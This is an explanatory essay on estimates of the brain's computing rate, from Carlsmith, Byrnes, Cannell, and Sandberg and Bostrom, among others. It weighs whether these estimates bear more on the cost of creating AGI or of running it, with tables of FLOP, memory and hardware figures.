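# Brain Emulation and the Compute Cost of AGI: Does It Tell Us More About Creating AGI or About Running It?

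## Which two costs are being compared, and where does the question come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do virtually any intellectual work a skilled human can. Human brains already do that work, so researchers have long used the brain to estimate how much computing an AGI would need. Their estimates bear on two costs. The cost of running an AGI is the computing the finished system uses each second. The cost of creating one covers all the research, failed attempts and computing that go into producing it. Forecasters care about both because they want to know when AGI will arrive (its timeline) and how fast the world will change afterwards (the takeoff), but it is not obvious which cost matters more for each question.

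The distinction between creating AGI and running it came up in late 2024, in the comments under cash and Taylor's *Counting AGIs* (2024), a forum essay of 26 November on how many copies of the first AGI its developer could run at once. Nathan Helm-Burger, who had spent a few months researching the brain's computing rate, pointed to processes that most estimates of that rate leave out. Besides exchanging fast electrical signals, brain cells run protein signalling cascades (chains of chemical reactions inside the cell) and make lasting changes in gene expression (which genes a cell uses to make proteins, and how much). Helm-Burger thought these processes were too slow to change the estimate much, but he mentioned them because they show how complex the brain's computation and learning are. He believed one group of people greatly underestimates this complexity and another overestimates it. Steven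 Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, replied that the slow processes are "much more relevant to how hard it is to create AGI" than to how hard it is to run one.

Byrnes then qualified this, writing that people easily mistake their own ignorance of a system for complexity in the system. In his example, the compressed code of a chess program is an inscrutable mess to someone who knows nothing about chess, but a programmer who knows the game can get such a program basically working in a few days. Similarly, a cascade that looks hopelessly intricate to a biologist may simply add one to a counter or store a certain kind of memory under certain conditions.

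Byrnes claimed that the slow processes matter more for creating AGI than for running it. He also suggested that they may not make creating it very hard either, once somebody has the right framework. The chess example only partly supports this suggestion. People invented chess and wrote down its rules, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for the brain, and finding them may be most of the work of creating AGI.

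### Neurons, synapses and operations

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the standard picture of the biology. The brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a short electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. At the end of the fibre, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse, and a human brain has at least 100 trillion of them. Neuroscientists often summarise the effect of a spike at a synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight.

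Experience changes both the brain's weights and the way its neurons respond to inputs. These changes happen over minutes to days, and the rules that govern them are the brain's update rules. Many of the slow processes in Helm-Burger's comment belong to this category, because they affect how the brain will compute later more than what it is computing now.

A computer's work is usually measured in floating point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers. A FLOP count measures total work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the rate. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. Helm-Burger's estimate was near the same figure, and Byrnes's was lower. They need only assume that enough arithmetic can reproduce what neurons achieve, not that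 neurons do arithmetic. FLOP/s is an incomplete measure of a computer, since a machine with too little memory, or one that moves data too slowly, will leave its arithmetic units idle.

Slow processes add little to the computing rate because they need few updates. The rate a process requires is the number of operations per update multiplied by the number of updates per second. A quantity updated once a minute gets 6,000 times fewer updates than one updated a hundred times a second, so it would need 6,000 times as many operations per update to require the same computing rate.

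Byrnes describes a good example in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or only after several days. Neurons in one region of the cortex seem to bridge the gap with two molecular changes, which begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A program could represent both changes with a pair of timers, which would take very little computation. But a scientist who assumed that the neurons' behaviour depends only on the last few seconds might collect data that made no sense.

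The saving depends on how the programmer writes the model. Two timers take little compute because they track the effects of the molecular changes. A program that simulated every chemical reaction along the way would lose much of the saving.

### A fixed cost and a cost per use

Developers train most modern AI systems. They start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, let it work through examples or practice games, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers until the program performs well. Running the system means using it after training. Training compute is the total FLOP used in the training run that produces the finished system. Running compute, often called inference compute, is the FLOP/s that one finished system needs to work at human speed.

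Carlsmith's small example is a program that recognises what is in a picture. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. The developer trains it only once. Classifying a million pictures takes about a thousandth of the compute used in training, and classifying a billion takes about the same amount as training. Running ten copies at once requires ten times the computing rate of one copy but no further training, because the developer can copy the trained numbers like any other file.

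The same split applies to people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes calculated that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work, or about 20 instance-years. An instance-year is the computation needed to run one copy of a system at human speed for one year. Byrnes compared this with a figure from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who put the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million". Training takes more computation than a year of running in both cases, but the two ratios differ by a factor of roughly ten million. Byrnes wrote that he had no great explanation for the gap.

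### Four quantities that people confuse

The phrase "the compute needed for a brain" can refer to any of these:

1. The cost of running a detailed emulation, in FLOP/s. A brain emulation is a program that reproduces a brain's components and their interactions at some chosen level of biological detail. Byrnes imagines its source code as an enormous list, in which each numbered neuron has such-and-such properties and connects to other numbered neurons through such-and-such types of synapse.

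2. The cost of running an equivalent algorithm, also in FLOP/s. This program accomplishes what the brain's parts accomplish without copying how they do it. Its source code would look like an unusually complicated machine learning project, with readable names such as "value function" for its parts and large tables of learned numbers to go with them.

3. The cost of training the system once, in FLOP.

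4. The cost of the research that tells people which system to build and train. Some of this is research compute, the FLOP that go into experiments and failed attempts. Much of it is not computing at all.

Byrnes illustrates the gap between an emulation and an equivalent algorithm with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate the calculator's chip, tracking how thousands of transistors and wires affect one another, and read the product off the simulated chip. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. An estimate of the compute needed to emulate the brain can therefore be far higher than the compute needed to run an AGI. Carlsmith asks what rate of computation would be enough, and says that his methods don't directly show the minimum.

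People have long confused the cost of running AGI with the cost of creating it. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of AI that emphasised the date when available computers would match the brain's computing power. One objection is that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software to do what a brain does, and that software may be very hard to write. Both men knew of this objection and replied to it. Moravec argued that computer power was setting the pace for AI. Carlsmith applies the objection to machine learning, where training a system takes more hardware than running it, and also takes data.

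Research is the hardest of the four to express in FLOP. A developer can begin the decisive training run only after somebody has worked out what to train and on what data, and that takes people, time, laboratory instruments and ideas. Carlsmith mentions an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording that shows how far a shortage of ideas can hold research back. They studied a simulated microprocessor with counterparts of the standard methods of neuroscience. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording could already observe and alter every part of the chip, so a better recording instrument would not have helped them, and it is hard to see how a faster computer would have.

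Still, the line between training and research is not fixed. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. A developer with plenty of compute may be able to train a system whose inner workings nobody could have designed by hand, using compute in place of some of the missing insight. How far compute can replace insight has a large effect on how much we can learn about creating AGI from estimates of the brain's computation.

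### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, which takes Byrnes's reply at face value, the brain's intricacy makes AGI harder to design but hardly any harder to run. He made this case earlier in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. Crustaceans have a cluster of some thirty neurons that produces a rhythm, and according to a book Byrnes quotes (he had not checked its references), decades of work have not fully explained how. Yet a programmer who needs a rhythm can write one in a single line of code. The hard part is reverse engineering, which means working out what the brain's parts accomplish and writing new code that accomplishes the same. Whoever does it must find out which of a cell's countless reactions matter and what they are for, and can then leave out most of the detail.

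If that is right, the brain's FLOP/s is weak evidence about timelines. Once affordable computers are fast enough, the date of AGI depends on when researchers find the design, so a better estimate of the compute needed to run AGI will not change the forecast much. The implications for takeoff are larger. Hardware keeps accumulating while the research goes on, so by the time somebody succeeds there may already be enough of it to run a great many copies. This situation is called a compute overhang, and it would make takeoff abrupt. Byrnes thought in 2023 that the overhang already existed.

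The other reading connects the estimate to the cost of creating AGI, because training a system requires running it many times. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go through about five million games against itself. If each move had taken ten times as much compute, the same amount of practice would have taken ten times as much too. An estimate of running compute can therefore be used to estimate training compute, which is part of the cost of creating AGI. Open Philanthropy commissioned Carlsmith's work with this use in mind. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was investigating when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system, and she needed the brain figures as an input. The simplest calculation of this type, the lifetime anchor, multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the number of seconds in a human upbringing.

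On this view, a lower estimate of the brain's FLOP/s implies that AGI will arrive sooner. The implications for takeoff are less direct. If a system needs more compute to run, fewer copies can run on a given amount of hardware, but its developer will also have needed more hardware to train it and can use that hardware to run copies once training is done.

The two readings are compatible up to a point, because they concern different facts about the brain. The brain's slow chemistry could add almost nothing to its computing rate but years to a designer's work, while the rate still determines the cost of training. The readings differ on how a forecaster should respond to new evidence. Suppose neuroscientists established that a tenth of the computing rate in Carlsmith's best guess is enough. Someone who thinks AGI is delayed by the lack of a design would expect about ten times as many copies to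 run on the same hardware, but would barely change the expected date. Someone who thinks AGI is delayed because training is too expensive would expect it sooner.

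## How much computation does it take to run a system as capable as a brain?

Most estimates of the brain's computing rate come from counting the signals that pass between neurons. These range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The philosopher Paul Thagard, who also counted proteins, got 10²¹. Carlsmith found that many of these estimates were informal and came with little justification. He consulted more than 30 experts for his own report. Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate, though he thinks it is too high.

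Carlsmith compares his search for a sufficient rate of computation to planning a bridge after seeing only one other. Counting the bricks in the old bridge gives you a number that is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Four methods

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. He adds up the computation a program would need to model the brain's signals in enough detail to perform the same tasks as the brain.

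The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation required to the size of the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that each of its million output fibres carries a signal about edges and motion ten times a second, and that each signal takes 100 calculations to produce, which gives 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going. Neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The retina is among the best-understood pieces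 of neural tissue, so this gap is a reason to doubt the method.

Carlsmith also tried the functional method on the visual cortex, using a program that recognises images. It is easy to measure how much computation the program uses, but to scale that figure up, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how far the program falls short of human vision. He calls these guesses "very made-up" in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

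The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a rule of physics that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer using the same power could perform about 7×10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain's operations need not erase bits the way a computer's do, but several experts told Carlsmith they were confident the true requirement is far lower.

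The communication method estimates how much the brain computes from how much information it moves. Carlsmith reports two such estimates but did not check them. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain moves information no better than a single V100, a graphics chip (GPU) used for AI. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got a much higher figure.

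| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural networks fitted to the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from image recognition | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ |
| Limit | at most about 7×10²¹ |
| Communication, Christiano | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

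### The mechanistic method step by step

A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. Carlsmith therefore needs a model that reproduces those signals, but the model can leave out whatever else happens in the cell. He divides the computation required into three parts: ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and everything else.

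He begins with the number of times per second that a spike arrives at a synapse. Many earlier authors assumed that each synapse receives around 10 or even 100 spikes a second, but the brain could not afford this. One study of its energy use found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and multiplies:

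10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

Carlsmith then estimates how much arithmetic each of these events takes. In the simplest model, the program just adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes 1 FLOP. A more realistic model also tracks how the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which one author estimates 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his upper figure to allow for complications he may have missed. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

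A simulation also has to compute whether each neuron fires. A typical model recalculates the neuron's state a thousand times a second or more, whether or not any spikes have arrived, so this can take as much computation as the synapses do, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. A very simple rule, applied a hundred times a second, would take 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns would take about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, would take about 10¹⁷, which Carlsmith thinks is more than necessary.

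For learning, he allows from less than 1 FLOP to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. He adds nothing for other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells or the activity of non-neuronal cells. These signals affect what the brain does, but most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, and he doubts they would change the total much.

The overall range is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ is in the middle, and he gave a less than 10% chance that a system would need more than 10²¹. Ten V100 chips, which cost about $10,000 each in 2020, could in principle supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

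He found the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one. One argument applies the mechanistic method to a computer chip. A V100 has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. Neurons may likewise be the wrong unit to count. In recordings from living brains, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, so a program might be able to track ten numbers instead of thousands of cells. But a modeller who understands a system poorly can also leave out something essential, which would make the estimate too low.

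### Byrnes's case for a single gaming GPU

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for running a system that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. This is a higher bar than AGI as defined above. He also assumes that people have had about three years to make the algorithm more efficient, so his figure is for a mature AGI, and the first one could need much more.

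Byrnes makes several changes to Carlsmith's calculation:

- He uses 10¹⁴ synapses, because he traces the figure of 10¹⁵ to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times over. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. He settles on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second.
- He allows 1 FLOP for each of these events where Carlsmith allows up to 100. He cites a paper that explains some of the elaborate electrical behaviour of a neuron's branches as little more than a few logical ANDs and ORs, which would take far less than 1 FLOP per spike.
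- He then removes a further factor of perhaps 100 for the gap between emulating neurons and running an equivalent algorithm. He says that he is stating this factor without justification.
- He expects some additional savings because the brain spends effort on tasks such as smell, and because evolution has had almost no time to adapt it to science.

Taken literally, these changes would bring the total down to 10¹² FLOP/s or less. Byrnes stops at 10¹⁴, so most of the factor of 100 is a margin of safety. He needs some of that margin because his calculation doesn't count firing decisions separately. Izhikevich's model would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for those alone, ten times Byrnes's bound. This doesn't matter if his factor of 100 is real, but if programmers have to model individual neurons after all, 10¹⁴ is probably too low.

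In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU would be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. That card, which was already on sale, performs about 8×10¹³ FLOP/s. He gave 85% to the weaker claim that a single high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would be enough to run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for a somewhat similar question was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound, even though the AI in that question didn't have to be as capable.

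Byrnes thought that if his estimate was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute-force computation. In that case, the compute needed to run AGI would depend on how well its designers understood what they were building.

### Is memory the real limit?

Byrnes argues that a system as capable as a brain would need less memory than you would expect from the number of synapses, because an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information.

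Byrnes reaches this estimate by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB, and that it holds about 100 times as much knowledge of vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on as any person does. One person's knowledge of this type would then take up about 1 GB. He thinks roughly a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate the same amount. That is about a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses.

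The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 GB per second from its memory, so it could read all 10 GB a hundred times a second. Byrnes doubts it would need to, because people often fail to notice a connection until someone prompts them, which would be odd if the brain searched everything it knew for every thought.

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their text alone might take up 3 GB after compression, and possibly much more, so he raised his limit for the whole brain to 100 GB. He also decided that he had not distinguished carefully between the useful information a brain holds and its capacity to store information. A brain that is learning may need to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case one is right, which takes far more storage than the beliefs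 it acts on. Byrnes guessed that fewer than 1% of spikes involve these hypotheses, and he did not change his probabilities.

The larger figure would require 100 GB, which would not fit in the card's 24 GB of memory. Even if it did, the card could read all of it only ten times a second.

Jacob Cannell, who has written his own brain-based forecasts of AGI, accepts 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second as a reasonable estimate, but replied in the comments that a gaming GPU still couldn't run a system as capable as a brain. The GPU reaches its quoted speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning most possible connections between nearby neurons don't exist, so a program using the chip's fast mode would have to fill the gaps with zeros and multiply those too. Cannell estimates that this would require processing at least 10¹⁵ table entries 100 times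 a second, or at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Cannell also considers memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. A GPU works efficiently when it can fetch a number once and use it many times, but a single running brain model would use each synaptic weight about once per fetch, so it would need around one byte of data per operation. That comes to 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and the RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹². He concludes that one model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 of these cards.

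Storing a brain-sized model may take many more chips than doing its arithmetic. Another commenter assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second, and found that 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could do the arithmetic. But at one byte per connection, the weights would take up 68 terabytes. The H100 version he had in mind holds 80 GB, so storing the weights would take about 850 chips.

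Byrnes answers that a program need not store a number for every synapse, since the knowledge in the synapses would fit in far less space. But Cannell thinks a compact representation usually takes more computation to use, because the program must process much of it to get any one fact out. He argues that the brain uses more synapses to reduce the computation it must do.

If Cannell is right, the brain should get much more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact language model does. Byrnes tested this against GPT-3. He estimated that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 use about 3×10¹¹ FLOP, and treated the two passes together as roughly one thought. If a thought takes a person 0.3 seconds and occupies a tenth of a cortex that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it uses 3×10¹² FLOP. By this count, GPT-3 is ten times as efficient as the brain. Cannell recalculated and found the two about equal,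 within the uncertainty. He added that the brain learns language from far less text than GPT-3 did, and that its extra synapses may make this possible.

I think this calculation is too rough to give more than the sign of the answer, and even Cannell's version doesn't show the brain getting far more out of each FLOP. That favours Byrnes when the system is using existing knowledge, but it doesn't settle what happens when the system has to learn. Byrnes believes that a real AGI must keep learning while it runs, and the extra synapses may be what provides the capacity for learning. After reading Cannell's criticism of a draft, Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly.

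The bandwidth problem is also worst when only one copy is running. A data centre that runs many copies of the same system can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. This advantage shrinks as the copies learn different things and their weights diverge.

### Arguments for a higher figure

The best-known evidence that neurons do more than Carlsmith's simple models allow comes from a 2021 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They took a detailed simulation of one type of cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from how these receptors make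 inputs interact in the neuron's branches.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network uses about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. With one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons, the brain would need 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, which is more than he thought likely. He didn't treat this as strong evidence. A smaller network might do equally well, and the brain may not depend on such exact predictions. Needing a deep network to predict a neuron also doesn't mean that the neuron has the network's abilities, just as a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does even though it may take a supercomputer to predict one.

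Later work confirmed his suspicion about smaller networks. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with built-in memory that decays at different speeds. A version that first adds up the inputs along each branch accurately predicted the same kind of simulated neuron with only 8,104 adjustable parameters. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the model needs about 1.6×10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6×10¹⁸ for the brain. This rough estimate is about a thousand times lower than the one based on the seven-layer network, but still more than ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

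Some evidence, however, suggests that an estimate based on rodent cells might be too low for people. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated human and rat neurons from the same layers of the cortex. Artificial neural networks of every depth tested predicted the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron. Human neurons have larger and more complex branches, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply. The drop in accuracy doesn't translate directly into FLOP, though.

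All these studies measure how hard it is to imitate a neuron. Nobody has shown that a brain-like system would perform worse if its neurons were simpler, and artificial networks do very well with units that only add up their inputs and apply a simple rule.

Estimates also come out high if they assume that a program must update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. Such a program would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Some parts of the brain do work very precisely, such as the neurons in an owl's hearing system that can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Carlsmith thinks such cases may be too rare to affect the total, but the total would be much higher if the rest of the brain needed similar precision.

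### Do slow processes add much?

We can check the claim that slow processes hardly affect the computation needed to run the system by calculating how much computation a slow process would have to use per update to match everything else combined.

Suppose everything else costs *B* FLOP/s, and that the slow process updates *N* neurons or synapses once every *T* seconds, at a cost of *c* FLOP each. The slow process then costs *N* × *c* / *T* FLOP/s. It breaks even with the rest of the system when:

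*c* = *B* × *T* / *N*

With Byrnes's budget of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one update per hour, *B* × *T* is 3.6×10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about 4 million FLOP per update for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons (a more exact count than the round 100 billion), or 3,600 FLOP per update for each of its 10¹⁴ synapses. The table gives the same calculation for other intervals. These figures are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements of the brain.

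| Time between updates | Break-even per neuron (FLOP) | Break-even per synapse (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,200 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 70,000 | 60 |
| 1 hour | 4.2 million | 3,600 |
| 1 day | 100 million | 86,400 |

A simulation can devote a lot of computation to processes that belong to the whole neuron, such as gene expression. A program could track 1,000 genes in every neuron, let each gene influence all the others, and update them once an hour, with each update taking about 2 million FLOP per neuron. This would increase the computation needed to run the system by roughly half, which is small compared with the disagreements above. A model that summarised the genes' effects in a few numbers would add almost no computation.

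Synapses leave less room. In the simplest learning rules Carlsmith considers, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. A synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second receives 360 to 3,600 an hour. If it applied a 5-FLOP rule at every spike, it would use 1,800 to 18,000 FLOP an hour, or between half and five times the break-even amount. Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 FLOP per spike comes to 36,000 to 360,000 FLOP an hour, or 10 to 100 times the break-even amount. So he leaves plenty of room for slow processes, but his upper allowance for learning wouldn't fit within Byrnes's budget.

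Carlsmith's evidence on timing suggests that the fast processes in learning account for most of its computation. Adult brains appear to grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day, and over two weeks adult mice gain and lose only 3 to 5% of the small outgrowths that carry many of their synapses. These events are too rare to add much to the total, even if each one took an enormous amount of computation. Cells also need time and resources to build new receptors and channels, which probably limits how often they can do so.

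The claim that slow processes add little computation would fail if a slow change depended on a fast calculation. A synapse may take an hour to change its strength, but the change can depend on whether two neurons fired within a few milliseconds of each other. Updating one extra quantity at every synapse each millisecond, at 1 FLOP per update, would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's budget. Often a program can avoid updating so frequently. If a quantity only fades at a known rate, the program can wait until the next spike and calculate how far it has faded. That doesn't work if many quantities affect one another between spikes, and the neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that fast and slow processes in the nervous system do interact.

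Slow processes would also take a lot of compute if the program had to simulate the chemistry itself. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Upinder Bhalla that chemical reactions in a neuron perform about a million "computations" per second. If each of these took 1 FLOP, simulating the brain's chemistry would require almost 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program can avoid this only if its author can replace the reactions with something simpler, like the pair of timers for learned taste aversion, and finding that replacement is part of the work of creating the system.

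Even then, they take up memory. One extra byte for every synapse comes to 100 terabytes, unless the information can be compressed as Byrnes expects. Reading all of it once an hour would use about 3% of one RTX 4090's bandwidth, but storing it would take more than 4,000 of the cards.

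## Why does a detailed brain emulation need so much more computation?

The estimates of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assume that a programmer can leave out most of what goes on inside a neuron. An emulation leaves out much less. It has to calculate what each of the brain's components is doing at every moment, even if that component doesn't matter for the task at hand, so the computation required depends mainly on how small the components are. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

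### From groups of neurons down to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. The table gives their figures for six of them.

| What the program tracks | Number of things tracked | Updates per second | Computation (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Single neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁵ connections | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
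| Voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | 10¹⁶ quantities | 10,000 | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Small molecules as well | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Proteins as well | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| Every molecule separately | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3×10¹⁴ |

The cost depends on how many things the program tracks, how many operations it takes to update one of them, and how many updates each one needs per second. These numbers multiply, and finer detail usually raises more than one of them. A program that tracks every molecule has ten billion times as many things to follow as one that tracks connections between spiking neurons. It also has to update each of them 10¹⁵ times a second instead of a thousand, because molecules move so fast. (The entry for spiking neurons seems to contain a slip. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 FLOP per update, so their own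 inputs multiply to 10¹⁹.)

In practice, the main choice is whether to model a neuron's shape. A point neuron has none. In the simplest version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the program tracks only each neuron's voltage. Arriving spikes push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it drifts back towards a resting value. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that this model takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which also track how channels in the membrane open and close, take from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

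A compartment model represents the neuron's shape by dividing the cell body and branches into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and letting current flow between neighbouring segments. One branch can then respond strongly to inputs that arrive together while the rest of the cell stays quiet, which a point neuron can't do. Each segment needs its own equations, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of segments. Two to five may be enough for many purposes, but some models use thousands.

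Including chemistry means tracking more quantities in every compartment. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a hundred small molecules in each, or a thousand substances once they include proteins. The most detailed simulations follow individual atoms. Zanichelli and colleagues write that these typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of real time, and a few microseconds at best, although a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. They think it unrealistic to simulate even a single neuron this way for a useful length of time, and expect atomic simulations to help mainly by supplying numbers for coarser models.

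Nobody knows which level an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, meaning you can predict what happens at a large scale without following everything at a smaller one. A physicist can predict the light of a laser without tracking each atom in it. Turbulent fluids don't allow this, because tiny disturbances keep growing into large ones. If the brain behaved this way at every scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

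Most people at the 2007 workshop expected an emulation to work somewhere between the level of spiking neurons and that of small molecules. Two thought early emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes until researchers learned what they could leave out. Including those states would take at least 10²⁷ FLOP/s. On the roadmap's figures, simulating electrical compartments instead would reduce the computation a hundred thousandfold. The first emulation could therefore need far more computation to run than later ones.

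### A current estimate for the human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues analyse two scenarios, a minimal one with point neurons and one they call moderately complex. In the second, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Each synapse draws on a limited pool of resources that runs down when spikes arrive in quick succession and recovers afterwards. The program updates everything 10,000 times a second. For a human brain, this comes to:

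86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0×10¹⁷ FLOP/s

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The synapses account for about 98% of the computation, so the total is still about 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A synapse takes much less computation to simulate than a neuron, but the brain has about 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

This total is around 700 times lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrical compartments. They assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron, while the newer scenario has five per neuron.

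An H100 performs 67 trillion FLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic, so the emulation would need about 200,000 of these chips. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the emulation within reach of systems like xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But the chips reach that peak only in the fast mode, which doesn't suit the brain's sparse wiring, as Cannell pointed out about gaming cards. With ordinary arithmetic, Colossus would manage about half of what the emulation needs. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 would roughly double the speed, but the cluster would still fall just short.

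Memory bandwidth raises the hardware requirement much further. If the state of one synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means fetching 2.7×10¹⁹ bytes per second, which would take nine million H100s. Reusing data that is already on the chip might reduce that number tenfold, to about 900,000.

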